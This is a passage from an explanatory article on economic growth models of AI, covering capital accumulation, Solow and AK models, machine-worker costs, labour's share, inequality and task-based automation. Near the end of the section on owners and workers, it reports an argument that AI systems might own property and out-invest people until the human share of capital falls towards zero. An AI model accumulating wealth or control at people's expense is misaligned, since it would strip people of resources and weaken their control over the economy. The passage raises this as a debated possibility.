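# Compounding investment and accelerating growth in economic models of AI

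## How output, investment and capital feed each other

Economic growth is the rise over time in output, the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Statisticians measure output as gross domestic product (GDP). Part of each year's output becomes capital, meaning the machines, buildings, chips and other produced goods that people use to make more goods and services. The added capital raises later output, and part of that output again becomes capital. Economists have built models around this loop since the late 1930s, and many models of how artificial intelligence (AI) might change growth still center on it.

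Despite this loop, output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, with no sign of speeding up (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). A standard explanation is that machines need workers, and an economy cannot turn its output into workers the way it turns output into machines. In the models, AI is a possible way around that limit.

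Four quantities describe the loop. Y is output per year and K is the stock of capital. The investment share e is the fraction of output that goes into new capital, and depreciation δ is the fraction of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The stock of capital then changes at the rate

dK/dt = eY − δK

that is, new capital minus lost capital. (Many papers write s, for saving, where this equation has e. In an economy closed to the rest of the world, saving and investment are the same amount.) For a sense of scale, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the US capital stock in 2019 at around $70 trillion and GDP at around $20 trillion. Suppose that such an economy invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year. It builds $5 trillion of new capital, loses $3.5 trillion of old, and ends the year with 2.1% more than it had.

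### Three kinds of growth

Whether the next 2.1% comes more easily or less easily depends on how much output the extra capital brings. Economists call this response the returns to capital, and a simple way to write it is

Y = AK^θ

where A stands for technology and everything else that stays the same, and θ is the percentage rise in output that follows a 1% rise in capital. Putting this into the equation for the loop and dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital:

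growth rate of K = eAK^(θ−1) − δ

If θ is below one, the exponent θ−1 is negative, so the first term shrinks as capital accumulates and growth slows. If θ is exactly one, K drops out of the right-hand side and growth stays at the same percentage forever, which is exponential growth. If θ is above one, every addition to capital raises the growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises so fast that the equations give infinite values at a finite date, which many authors call a singularity. Here is the $70 trillion economy under each assumption, with the same investment share and depreciation.

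| θ | Growth of capital at $70 trillion | At $140 trillion | At $280 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.1% | capital stops near $120 trillion | – |
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 2.1% | 5.1% | 9.3% |

With θ at one third, the economy ends up with about 70% more capital but only about 20% more output, and from then on all of its investment goes into replacing what wears out. Without depreciation, capital would keep growing, but its growth rate would still fall towards zero. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) finds the same dividing line in a model without depreciation where investment also improves technology. Growth in that model is polynomial (a power of time, always slowing in percentage terms) when the combined returns are below one, exponential when they equal one, and hyperbolic when they are above one.

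The rule also covers economies with many inputs, provided that all of them are accumulable, meaning that investing output can increase them. Suppose that multiplying every input by r multiplies output by r^d. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output then follows dY/dt ∝ Y^(2−1/d), so growth is exponential when d is one and hyperbolic when d is larger. Their derivation assumes that the economy splits its investment so that the inputs keep their proportions. That need not be the best split, but if it leads to hyperbolic growth, an economy without severe market failures should do at least as well.

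A model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which inputs can be accumulated through investment. Human labour today cannot be, and this determines how the standard model behaves.

### The Solow model

The earliest models of the loop, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar in the 1930s and 1940s, made output proportional to capital. *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (Solow, 1994) describes the problems this caused. In these models, capital and output must both grow at the investment share times the ratio of output to capital. If an economy invests 15% of its output, net of depreciation, and has capital worth three years of output, both grow by 5% a year. But labour supply also limits growth. If the workforce grows by 1% a year and the labour needed per unit of output falls by 2% a year, output can grow by only 3% a year before workers run out, and if it grows more slowly, unemployment keeps rising.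 Nothing in the model makes the two rates equal. The model also implied that any country with spare rural labour could raise its long-run industrial growth simply by investing a larger share of its income. Solow said in his Nobel lecture that this recipe "sounded implausible to me", and in the 1994 paper he remarks that if development were that easy, it would be hard to see why more poor countries had not done it.

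His alternative came in 1956. Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, traced the trouble to the assumption that machines and workers combine only in fixed proportions, and let firms vary the mix. A common version of the model is

Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

where L is the number of workers. The exponent of one third reflects capital's share of national income, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put at 33%. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone multiplies it by only 1.26. Davidson gives the intuition: keep adding machines with the same number of workers, and eventually all the workers have their hands full with the machines they already run.

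To see where this economy ends up, write k for capital per worker and n for the growth rate of the workforce. Output per worker is k^(1/3), and capital per worker changes at the rate

dk/dt = e k^(1/3) − (n + δ)k

The last term is the investment that it takes to replace worn-out machines and to equip new workers. Because k^(1/3) flattens out while (n + δ)k keeps climbing, the two terms must meet, and k settles where they do. There,

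k = (e/(n + δ))^(3/2), and output per worker = (e/(n + δ))^(1/2)

If the country doubles its investment share and keeps it there, capital per worker eventually rises by a factor of 2^(3/2), about 2.83, and output per worker by the square root of two, about 1.41. That is all it gets. (Solow measured output after depreciation, so his own formula has only n in the denominator, but the factor of 1.41 comes out the same.)

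Growth speeds up temporarily when the investment share rises. For example, if the workforce grows by 1% a year and capital depreciates by 5% a year, capital and output both grow by 1% before the rise. Doubling the investment share initially raises capital growth to 7% a year and output growth to 3%. As machines per worker accumulate, each new one adds less, and output growth gradually falls back to 1%, though the country remains permanently richer than it would have been.

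In this model, output per person keeps rising only if technology keeps improving, and the rate of improvement is set outside the model. Capital amplifies the effect of that improvement. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more capital, and the capital raises output again. With a capital exponent of one third, technology that would add 1% a year on its own eventually makes output per worker grow by 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5%, a year. With an exponent of 0.9, the same 1% would become 10%. Growth can therefore be much faster than today's even if the exponent stays below one.

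### The AK model and the knife-edge

In the 1980s a new generation of growth theorists went back to making output proportional to capital, and this time they gave a reason. In the AK model, named after its equation Y = AK, capital includes people's skills as well as machines, and this broader capital does not have diminishing returns. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) gives the growth rate as the investment share times A, minus depreciation. If A is one third and depreciation is 5%, an economy that invests 20% of its output grows permanently by 1.7% a year, and one that invests 40% grows five times as fast, by 8.3% a year. In the Solow model, the same doubling of the investment share produces only a one-time gain of 41%.

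Erdil and Besiroglu also account for the time investment takes to become productive capital. In their model, an average delay of two years lowers a growth rate of 3% to 2.8%, and one of 30% to 21%. The delay slows fast growth proportionally more, but growth remains exponential.

A more basic criticism is that the exponent on capital has to be exactly one. Solow credits Robert Lucas, one of the founders of the newer theory, with pointing out that even slightly diminishing returns would make permanent growth impossible. Solow adds that slightly increasing returns would make output infinite in a finite time. If the exponent is 1.05, 20% more capital brings a little over 21% more output, a difference from strict proportionality that might be too small to detect in data. Yet if the economy invests a tenth of its output, and its capital is worth one year of output, then output becomes infinite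 in about 200 years. With the more realistic ratio of three years, it takes about 600. Delaying this for a million years would require an exponent of about 1.00001. Economists call an assumption like this a knife-edge, because a tiny deviation in either direction completely changes the result. Solow thought one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck". He also read the evidence as leaning, if anything, against constant returns to capital.

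This is a strong objection to the AK model as a theory of growth for all time, but a weaker one to using the model for a few decades. If the exponent in Solow's example is 0.95, growth fades slowly, starting at 10% a year and still at 5% after 200 years. After 20 years, exponents of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 give growth rates of about 9%, 10% and 11%. These economies would be hard to tell apart in data, and for most purposes the difference would not matter.

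### How easily one input replaces another

Another way to escape diminishing returns doesn't require a finely tuned exponent. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of butter rises 1% relative to margarine and a café cuts its use of butter relative to margarine by 3%, the elasticity between them is 3. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a shopper wants one of each whatever the prices, and extra left shoes are worthless.

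If the elasticity is below one, each input is essential, and the scarcer one limits output however plentiful the other becomes. The plentiful input can sustain production more or less alone when the elasticity is above one. Suppose that capital and labour have equal weight in production, and that one unit of each makes one unit of output. If capital then rises to 100 units while labour stays the same, an elasticity of 0.5 gives an output of 1.98, which can't rise past 2 however much capital is added. With an elasticity of one, as the Solow model above assumes, output reaches 10. With an elasticity of 2, it reaches about 30, and it gets closer to being proportional to capital as capital grows further.

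Solow's 1956 paper already included that last case, in a worked example with an elasticity of 2. Capital per worker in the example either settles down or grows forever, depending on whether the economy is productive enough and saves enough for capital to keep outgrowing the workforce. If it does, the economy comes to behave like an AK economy, even though the model doesn't assume an exponent of one. The knife-edge objection has much less force here, because any elasticity above one can produce this result, given enough saving.

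Capital and labour do not seem to be very good substitutes at present. Trammell and Korinek take the elasticity of substitution between them to be no greater than one today, so growth needs both a growing stock of machines and technology that makes workers more productive. The central question in their review is whether AI could raise this elasticity.

### Doubling times and "explosive" growth

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles its output in 35 years. At 10% a year, doubling takes a little over 7 years, and at 30% it takes about 2.6. Over 25 years, these rates multiply output by about 1.6, 11 and 700.

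Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth of 30% a year, a figure chosen because it is ten times the growth rate of the world economy since 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold but require world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count.

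*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead defines explosive growth as faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. An AK economy growing at a steady 35% a year passes the 30% threshold but doesn't meet this definition. An economy whose growth rate rises from 2% to 2.1% and then to 2.3% does meet it, though it may take most of a century to reach 30%. From here on, explosive growth means growth of 30% a year or more unless otherwise stated.

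### When the equations reach infinity

How long hyperbolic growth takes to reach infinity follows from a short calculation. Let X be output or capital, measured so that it starts at 1, and let it grow according to

dX/dt = gX^Φ

with Φ greater than one. At the start the growth rate is g. Collecting the terms in X on one side and integrating gives

X = [1 − (Φ − 1)gt]^(−1/(Φ−1))

The bracket shrinks as time passes. When it reaches zero, X is infinite, and that happens at

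t = 1/((Φ − 1)g)

With Φ = 1.5, the date is 100 years away if growth starts at 2% a year and 20 years away if it starts at 10%. The same formula gives Solow's 200 years when Φ is 1.05 and growth starts at 10%.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. Under Φ = 1.5, the growth rate at any moment equals 2 divided by the number of years left before output becomes infinite. In the economy that starts at 2%, growth takes 50 years to reach 4%. Output by then is 4 times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times under steady 2% growth, so to someone living through those years, the economy would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one that was growing well. Growth does not pass 30% until year 93.

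An accelerating growth rate does not always make X infinite at a finite date. If X log X replaces X^Φ in the growth equation, growth is double-exponential: the growth rate rises exponentially, but X stays finite at every date. An AK economy behaves in much the same way if its A, which Trammell and Korinek describe as how many machines a machine can build per year, improves by a constant percentage each year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the X log X case to question the knife-edge argument, which holds that exponential growth would be a coincidence because it requires Φ to be exactly 1. The growth rate fades if Φ is lower, and X becomes infinite in finite time if Φ is higher. But this argument assumes that growth follows a power of X, and other equations produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. These alternatives weaken the argument but don't establish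 which equation a real economy follows.

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. Davidson lists this among the objections to models of explosive growth, and reports that the power law his colleague David Roodman fitted to 12,000 years of world output reaches infinity by 2047. Such a date is best read as the point by which the model must have stopped describing reality, because something the equation leaves out has taken over. We can't infer from the date what that something is or how early it takes over.

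In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that the number of people would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, said the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. The curve itself was serious, and its projections stayed fairly accurate through the 1980s but began to go wrong around 1993. World population is now a little over 8 billion. Cohen said the equation did not account for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children.

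## Machines that can do the work of people

Capital runs into diminishing returns in the Solow model because machines accumulate and workers do not. If machines could do everything that workers do, an economy could turn part of its output into new labour, and additional equipment would no longer run short of hands. Trammell and Korinek start from the most extreme version of this case, in which machines and people are interchangeable:

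Y = AK + BL

Here L is the number of workers and B is what each produces in a year. A is what a unit of capital produces in a year without human help, so if A is 0.5, a machine takes two years to build a copy of itself. Because the equation adds the two terms instead of multiplying them, each new machine contributes as much as the last, however few workers there are.

### Growth from machines that build machines

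With this equation, the loop from output to capital becomes

dK/dt = e(AK + BL) − δK

and dividing by K gives

growth rate of K = eA − δ + eBL/K

The last term is the investment that people's own work pays for. It shrinks as capital outgrows the workforce, which leaves a long-run growth rate of

eA − δ

Even when machines can do all the work, growth depends on how fast they can reproduce. With the earlier investment share of 25% and depreciation of 5%, long-run growth is 5% a year if each machine produces the equivalent of 0.4 machines a year (an A of 0.4). Growth is 20% with an A of 1 and 45% with an A of 2. Only the last of these economies grows explosively, since passing 30% takes an A of more than 1.4. If A is below 0.2, the invested part of output doesn't cover the machines' wear, and capital stops growing at a finite level.

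### What a machine worker costs

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the answer depends on the cost of a machine worker, meaning an AI system that does as much work as an average employee. Both people and machine workers use ordinary equipment, and output is proportional to L^0.7 K^0.3, where L now counts people and machine workers together and K is only the equipment. Investment produces the most output when 70% of it goes to machine workers and 30% to equipment for them. Once machine workers far outnumber people, output is proportional to the total value of machine workers and equipment, as in an AK economy, and A rises by about 62% each time the cost of a machine worker halves.

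The table applies this to their figures for US capital and GDP and a workforce of 165 million, with the same investment share and depreciation as above.

| Cost of a machine worker | A | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 0.2 | about 0% |
| $110,000 | 0.4 | 5% |
| $30,000 | 1 | 20% |
| $18,000 | 1.4 | 30% |
| $11,000 | 2 | 45% |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost of a machine worker at about $15,000. They start from an estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and calculate what it would cost to match that with AI hardware at 2023 prices. At that cost A is about 1.6, and growth reaches 30% a year if the economy invests around a fifth of its output. But the $15,000 doesn't include a robot body, and it is based on the assumption that AI software is as efficient as the brain. The brain figure is also very uncertain. *AI industrial takeoff* (2026), a series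 of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives it a plausible range that spans a factor of 10,000. If a machine worker costs ten times as much as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, A falls to 0.32 and growth to 3% a year, which is close to the world economy's average since 1900.

The LessWrong series calculates A differently. Governments publish input-output tables, which record how much each industry uses of inputs such as steel, electricity and machinery. The series combines the US tables for 398 sectors with data on each sector's equipment and how fast it wears out, adds the robots and computers that would replace the workers, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. With technology otherwise unchanged and factories running at emergency levels, the answer is about 79% a year, enough to double the economy in under a year. The series estimates that reaching that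 rate would take several years, because today's economy has too many services and consumer goods and too little mining and heavy manufacturing.

If depreciation is 5% and the economy grows by 79% a year when everything is reinvested, A is about 0.84. An economy that invested a quarter of its output would then grow by 16% a year. The series also reports doubling times of around two years at "moderate savings rates", but by the same formula, doubling that fast requires investing about half of output, twice the share in the examples above.

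Both calculations suggest that machines could reproduce several times faster than the 0.2 they need to sustain themselves, but they differ on how much cheap labour helps. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, cheaper machine workers raise A without limit, because a firm can always make up for scarce equipment with more workers. In the input-output tables, every product requires inputs in fixed proportions. A robot with a $30,000 body would earn back its cost in about six weeks, but even free labour would barely raise the maximum growth rate, because steel mills and machine shops would still take as long to build more steel mills and machine shops. Real firms can change their mix of inputs to some extent, so the effect of cheap labour is probably somewhere between the two results.

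### When the machines also improve

So far A has been constant. If it improves at a constant rate g from a starting value A₀, the long-run growth rate becomes

eA₀e^(gt) − δ

which is double-exponential growth. Suppose that A starts at 0.4 and improves by 2% a year. Growth starts at 5%, reaches 15% after 35 years and passes 30% after 63. In an ordinary Solow economy, the same 2% improvement each year would only keep growth steady.

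Automation also changes which technologies are worth developing. In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagine an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots, each equivalent to one worker. Making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. In reality, innovation has mostly saved labour, which they take as evidence that labour is still the bottleneck. They draw the same conclusion from steady growth in the richest countries, since each advance in technology would permanently raise the growth rate if capital could already replace workers. Trammell adds in a note that new kinds of goods might slow or even block the acceleration, though he doubts that they would do so permanently.

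### Close substitutes

Machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for people to sustain growth. Write ε for the elasticity of substitution, and let

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

where a is the weight of capital in production. If ε is above one, ρ lies between zero and one. As capital outgrows labour, the second term becomes negligible and output approaches a^(1/ρ)AK, which is what the machines would produce with no workers at all. Long-run growth is then

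e a^(1/ρ)A − δ

provided that this is positive. In the earlier example with equal weights and an elasticity of 2, the economy with 100 units of capital made about 0.3 units of output per unit of capital. With more and more capital this falls towards 0.25, and an economy that invests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year ends up growing by only 1.25%. If the elasticity is 5, capital on its own makes 0.42 per unit and growth is 5.5%.

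As in Solow's example, an elasticity above one doesn't guarantee lasting growth. The economist Brian Albrecht bases his criticism of Trammell and Patel on this point in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). For capital to grow without bound, he argues, the return on one more machine must stay above depreciation plus the return that savers demand, however many machines there already are. He adds that rapid progress in AI makes this harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33% forever. If it doesn't, capital's share of national income might rise to 70% or 80% and then level off.

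The requirement is correct, but 33% is probably too high. Machines become obsolete when better ones replace them, so a calculation that counts the falling value of the old machines should also count the higher A of the new ones. *AI industrial takeoff* similarly notes of its own figures that if technology were held fixed, nothing would become obsolete and a large share of measured depreciation would disappear.

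### When costly robots become worth building

Machines that can do any job might exist and still be too expensive to use. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), modelled an economy that starts this way. In his model, wages rise with output while computers get cheaper, and investors start building machine workers once a machine's earnings at the going wage cover its cost. Trammell and Korinek use the same logic to show that rising wages are enough to make robots worth building, even if robots never get cheaper.

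In their version, the owner of some capital can use it either as equipment for workers or as robots that do the workers' jobs. Building robots pays once

K/L > c × α/(1 − α)

where c is the cost of a robot and α is the exponent on equipment. With α at 0.3 and about $424,000 of capital per US worker, a robot that could do any job would be worth building at any price below roughly $1 million. A $5 million robot would not be, but if capital per worker grows by 2% a year, it will be in about 80 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that as long as it is possible at some price to build machines that can do all work, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable.

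Growth does not necessarily jump when that happens. When a $1 million robot just breaks even, A is only about 0.09, less than half the value needed for a 25% investment share to replace machines as they wear out. The economy still depends on better technology to raise A, and 0.09 is far below the 1.4 that explosive growth requires.

Hanson's own results are much more dramatic, mainly because of computer prices. He assumes that they halve every two years, that other technology improves by 1% a year and that population grows by 1.5%. Before machines replace workers, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% and doubles in 18 months. He gets this even with diminishing returns to all inputs together, which he assumed in order to keep the estimate conservative. The growth rate after automation comes from

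(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / 0.23 ≈ 45%

where 35% is the yearly fall in computer prices, 0.27 is the combined weight of labour and computers in production, and 0.23 is what remains after subtracting the weights of all accumulable inputs from one. If computer prices stopped falling, the formula would give 1%/0.23, or 4.3%, no faster than before automation.

### Automating only the production of machines

The growth in these models comes from machines making machines, so machines might not need to replace people anywhere else. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where capital alone makes capital goods, while consumer goods still need workers. Capital grows at eA − δ as before. If consumption is

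C = ((1 − e)K)^α L^(1−α)

then it grows α times as fast as capital. With capital growing by 20% a year and α at one third, consumption grows by 6.7%, which is several times today's rate, and workers who make consumer goods go on receiving two thirds of the income from them.

This combination of fast growth and a stable labour share depends on an elasticity of exactly one in consumer goods. If the elasticity is higher, the labour share falls, and if it is lower, consumption can't grow faster than the productivity of the workers who make consumer goods, however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat the stable share as a technical possibility and set it aside.

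*Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) works out the same idea for an economy with many industries and no technical progress. Its central assumption, called self-replication, is that the production of robots becomes fully automatic if capital becomes cheap enough relative to the cost of getting tasks done. This puts a ceiling on the price of robots relative to the cost of renting capital, while wages keep rising as capital accumulates. Any industry that can automate eventually does, provided it grows with the economy. This holds even if equipment in each industry is a poor substitute for tasks, because robots can take over the tasks.

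Ray and Mookherjee find that growth then continues without limit if some households are patient enough to keep investing, and that labour's share of income tends to zero. They also list what would prevent this second result:

- robots that cannot reproduce without people
- industries that cannot fully automate
- people who can go on raising their skill within an occupation without limit
- consumers who shift their spending towards goods and services that people make, as they get richer

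### The labour share and wages

In the equation Y = AK + BL, the labour share is BL/(AK + BL). If it starts at 60% and AK grows by 20% a year while BL stays the same, it falls to about 20% after ten years and 4% after twenty. Workers still earn B each, as much as they did at the start, but everything the economy adds goes to the owners of machines. This takes lasting growth as well as good substitutes. If eA is below δ, capital levels off and the labour share settles at 1 − eA/δ, which is 50% for an A of 0.1 and the usual 25% and 5%. (Albrecht treats perfect substitution as a separate route to a zero share, on the ground that it makes labour worthless, but in this equation a worker still produces B.)

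Labour's share of income also tends to zero when capital and labour are imperfect substitutes, as long as the elasticity of substitution between them is above one and capital keeps growing faster than labour. In the longer, earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek compare this to factory and handmade goods, which are close substitutes. When industrialisation made factory goods plentiful, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

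Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. As long as people remain slightly different from machines, a huge stock of machines makes people's contribution more valuable. If B is constant and the elasticity is ε, long-run wages grow at the growth rate of output divided by ε. If output grows by 20% a year, for example, wages grow by 10% a year with an elasticity of 2, which is far faster than they do now, and by 2% with an elasticity of 10. With perfect substitution, wages don't grow at all unless B improves.

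Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once the capital stock has caught up with the larger workforce. If the newcomers have a different mix, existing workers' total earnings must rise, although workers in the occupations where the newcomers do best may lose.

Better robots can lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment workers use. In Trammell and Korinek's two-sector model, robots work alone in one sector and people use equipment in the other. Capital moves to wherever it earns more, so when robots improve, owners invest more in robots and workers end up with less equipment. If equipment has an exponent of one third in the human sector's production function, doubling the efficiency of robots cuts wages by 29%. In that case, wages rise only if technology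 that raises workers' productivity improves more than half as fast as robots do.

Wages fall even faster in Hanson's model. Once machines can fill any job, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same work. If computer prices halve every two years, wages eventually halve at that rate too, and they may drop below what a person needs to live on. Hanson finds two ways people could still do well. They might own a steady fraction of the capital, so that their incomes would rise with output. Or the owners of capital might place a special value on services from real humans. If this keeps labour's share of income at even 5%, wages rise with output again, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

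There is some evidence for demand of this kind. Horses and sailboats once did much of the world's transport work, and Trammell and Korinek point out that total real spending on them has fluctuated since but hasn't approached zero. They suggest that people might stay in demand for services such as childcare, sport, the arts and religion. Horses are a mixed precedent, though, because spending on them goes to their owners and doesn't show whether the horses could support themselves.

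*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) reaches a more optimistic result with a model that treats AI as a separate kind of capital. In this model, better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds a threshold well above standard estimates. This is reassuring about AI that resembles past automation. It is less reassuring about full automation, because the estimates are based on machines that could not replace people throughout the economy, and full automation means that the elasticity has risen.

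Two further influences on wages, scarce land and the stages in which machines take over tasks, need models of their own.

### Owners and workers

If nearly all income goes to capital, a person's income depends on what they own. Trammell and Patel's essay applies this to the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich accumulated more capital while machines still needed workers, returns on capital fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. They argue that this effect disappears once machines can replace workers.

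They use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. They put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's capital earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

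Even 0.75 may be too low, because poorer households mostly own assets that would benefit much less than company shares. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a house contributes nothing to making robots or chips. Of the shares that American households own, the richest 1% hold 54% and the poorest half hold 1%. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for share ownership at well over 0.9. If the richest also keep saving more and earning higher returns, the gap will keep widening. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up, since the cheap labour that now attracts investment would no longer be worth much.

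Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they accumulate less capital, and workers with less capital to work with earn lower wages. This is a serious problem while people and machines still work together, but it matters less as machines approach perfect substitutes for people, because wages then hardly depend on the amount of capital. The harm from the tax is then slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept.

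Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection in *Dos Capital* (2026). He agrees that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises but says several of them are unstated. The essay assumes that people will still own the capital and be able to make sensible decisions about it, and that the law will protect their property at any scale. If AI systems can own property and invest better than people do, the same compounding that favours rich families over poor ones would favour the AI systems over all of them. The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in response to the essay, predicting that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. In the growth equations, K grows at the same rate whoever owns it, so they can't be used to predict who will own it.

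Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality between people would matter much if everyone became far richer. In an economy that has grown a hundredfold, a tax of 1% of output would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. That would be enough to support everyone comfortably, if whoever controlled the machines agreed to pay it.

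## Tasks that still need people

In the models so far, machines either assist workers or can replace them completely. Most real automation replaces people in some tasks but not others. A combine harvester threshes the grain, for example, but a farmer still decides what to plant. Economists describe this with task models, in which production consists of many tasks and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever costs less.

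*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) starts from a simple model, published by Joseph Zeira in 1998, that combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of one. If machines do a share α of the tasks, output is proportional to K^α L^(1−α), so the exponent on capital in the Solow model is the share of tasks that machines do. The larger this share, the faster the economy grows from the same improvement in technology.

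Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution. In Zeira's model, this should have raised both growth and capital's share of income, yet both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people might invent new tasks for workers as fast as machines take over the old ones. Aghion and his co-authors explored a different explanation, in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

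### Weak links

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links, limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices extremely fast, while a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

The model of Aghion and colleagues makes this precise. One worker produces one unit of any task that still needs people, and one unit of capital produces one unit of any task that doesn't. Write q for the share of tasks that need people and σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With workers and machines spread evenly over their own tasks, output is

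Y = A[(1 − q)(K/(1 − q))^ρ + q(L/q)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below one, ρ is negative. A very large K therefore makes the first term vanish, where with an elasticity above one it would dominate. As capital grows without limit, output approaches

Y = AL × (1/q)^(1/(1−σ))

which is finite as long as people do any of the tasks. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks. Output can then never exceed four times what the same workers would produce by doing everything themselves. It doubles once because each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and again because the other half of the tasks no longer holds anything back.

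The table shows how output and wages change as machines take over more tasks, with σ set to 0.5 and both A and the workforce set to 1.

| Tasks that need people | Output with unlimited capital | Output with 100 units of capital | Wage with 100 units of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 25 | 22 | 19 |
| 10% | 100 | 55 | 31 |
| 5% | 400 | 87 | 19 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 101 | 1 |

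The ceiling on output rises steeply as machines take over the last human tasks, but an economy with a fixed amount of capital stops benefiting well before then because machines become the scarce input. Wages rise at first because workers are concentrated on fewer tasks and the plentiful output of machines makes those tasks more valuable. Wages peak when people do about a tenth of the tasks, then fall. When people do only 1% of the tasks, a worker earns about as much as a machine. If the economy kept adding capital, wages would peak later and at a higher level before falling.

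Jones applies similar reasoning to single occupations. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to all the tasks they do besides reading scans. He expects Uber drivers to do worse, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

### A race between automation and falling prices

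Two forces determine how income is divided between capital and labour in this model:

capital's share / labour's share = ((1 − q)/q)^(1/σ) × (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ)

Automation lowers q and raises capital's share. Accumulating capital lowers that share, because the things machines make become so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on them, even though they buy more. The economist William Baumol described this second effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. In agriculture, the classic case, productivity rose enormously and farming's share of GDP shrank towards zero.

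The two forces can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, q shrinks exponentially, and in the long run output per worker grows at the rate

x/(1 − σ)

If σ is 0.3, for example, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2%. Aghion and his co-authors simulate an economy of this kind that starts with no automation. It grows steadily, and capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third, where it stays. Workers eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of the income. This would explain how two centuries of automation could have left growth and the labour share roughly unchanged.

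However, the balance depends on automation proceeding at a constant rate, and according to the paper, economists know too little about automation to say whether it should. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue that fast enough automation overcomes the constraint from the weak links. By the growth formula, growth of 30% a year with σ at 0.3 would require machines to take over 21% of the remaining human tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put the rate for US private business since 1950 at 1.7%. The economy would also need to build capital fast enough to equip the newly automated tasks. If it could not, growth would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines, as it does under full automation.

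*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives the speed of automation instead of assuming it. In its model, machines improve at a task as data about it accumulate, and they improve about as fast at the tasks firms are about to automate as at those already automated. Automation is then fast enough to raise capital's share of income even though tasks are poor substitutes, so a low elasticity of substitution doesn't by itself guarantee a stable labour share.

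### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure this race in US data. In their model, people and machines can each do any task, with productivity that varies by task and over time. A firm hands a task to machines when that becomes cheaper.

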